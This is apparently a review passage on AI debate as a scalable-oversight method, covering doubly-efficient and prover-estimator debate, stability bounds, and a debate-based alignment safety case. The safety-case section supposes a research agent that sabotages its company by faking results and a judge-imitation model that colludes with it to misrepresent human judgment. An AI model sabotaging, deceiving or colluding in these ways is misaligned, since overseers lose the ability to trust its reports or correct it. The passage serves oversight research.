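Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar condition for tasks that depend on many human judgments. A verifier can check one model's work by looking at only a few of those judgments if the result is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share ε of them were wrong. In their most efficient scheme, the number of judgments to check grows in proportion to 1/ε. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such scheme works for every task, because a result can depend on each individual judgment.

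### What formal debate results guarantee

A second model can help when the result is not robust. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues study debates about tasks that a person could check by reading a complete written argument, however long. One debater writes out the argument, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater can win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest case, the number of human judgments does not grow with the argument's length.

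When human judgments vary, the guarantee is weaker. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict from roughly 65 independent repetitions of the debate lowers the error to 5%. The theorem also requires that small changes in the judgments have a limited effect on the conclusion, and the number of judgments needed grows with the square of that effect.

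These results assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are the standard of correctness. They allow for random variation in the judgments but not for systematic errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debate can still work if the judge answers some questions incorrectly, which a weak judge is likely to do.

Writing out the complete argument can take a great deal of work. Debates that split a claim into ever smaller parts avoid this work but are open to obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim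 whose probability it considers too high or too low, says which, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so the prover gains little by hiding the flaw.

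The guarantee depends on a stability number, ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the debate splits the claim d times, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Any prover's average reward is at most that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small margin.

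Long chains of reasoning make this gap very small. If an argument has about 1,000 steps that must all be right, splitting it in half ten times reduces it to single steps. Each split has ρ = 2, so the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or about 0.0005. The estimator needs a great deal of computation to keep the margin below that. The theorem also requires that an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly. The protocol tends to reject correct arguments that are not stable enough, which is safe but not useful.

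The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so it does not certify any particular explanation, though it gives developers a reason to expect a well-trained prover to be mostly right. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and corrected. The 2023 theorem about varying judgments has a formal version in Lean, which rules out this kind of mistake in the proof but does not show that real judges satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

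### Judge accuracy in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where a judge's accuracy would enter an argument for deploying a system. A *safety case* lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will do no serious harm where its developer plans to use it. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate to give correct answers. The argument has four main claims:

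- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
- At that point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
- The remaining mistakes are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

The judge matters most for the second claim. A model that imitates human judges decides the debates, so the argument needs separate bounds on the systematic errors of the humans and of the imitation. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because these should average out over training. That is reasonable for training, which uses many verdicts, but an evaluator certifying one explanation can't rely on this averaging.

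Buhl and colleagues suggest supporting the first bound with trial debates on questions that have known answers, such as mathematics problems, but they list several reasons this evidence could fail. Performance on such questions may not carry over to questions without known answers, people may have unnoticed biases, and it is unclear how small the systematic error would need to be. The imitation could also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they call the overall argument "not strong with current techniques".

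Nobody can tell where the judge will fail, so the sketch assumes every mistake is as harmful as possible. It then argues that successful sabotage would take many bad actions. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes 10 mistakes on average, which is acceptable only if sabotage takes considerably more than 10. If one wrong explanation could cause the harm, the same error rate would be far too high.

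*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a system that already exists. The criticism also applies to evidence about judges, because a bound on a judge's errors measured before deployment would need to be measured again whenever the explainer, the questions or the training changed.
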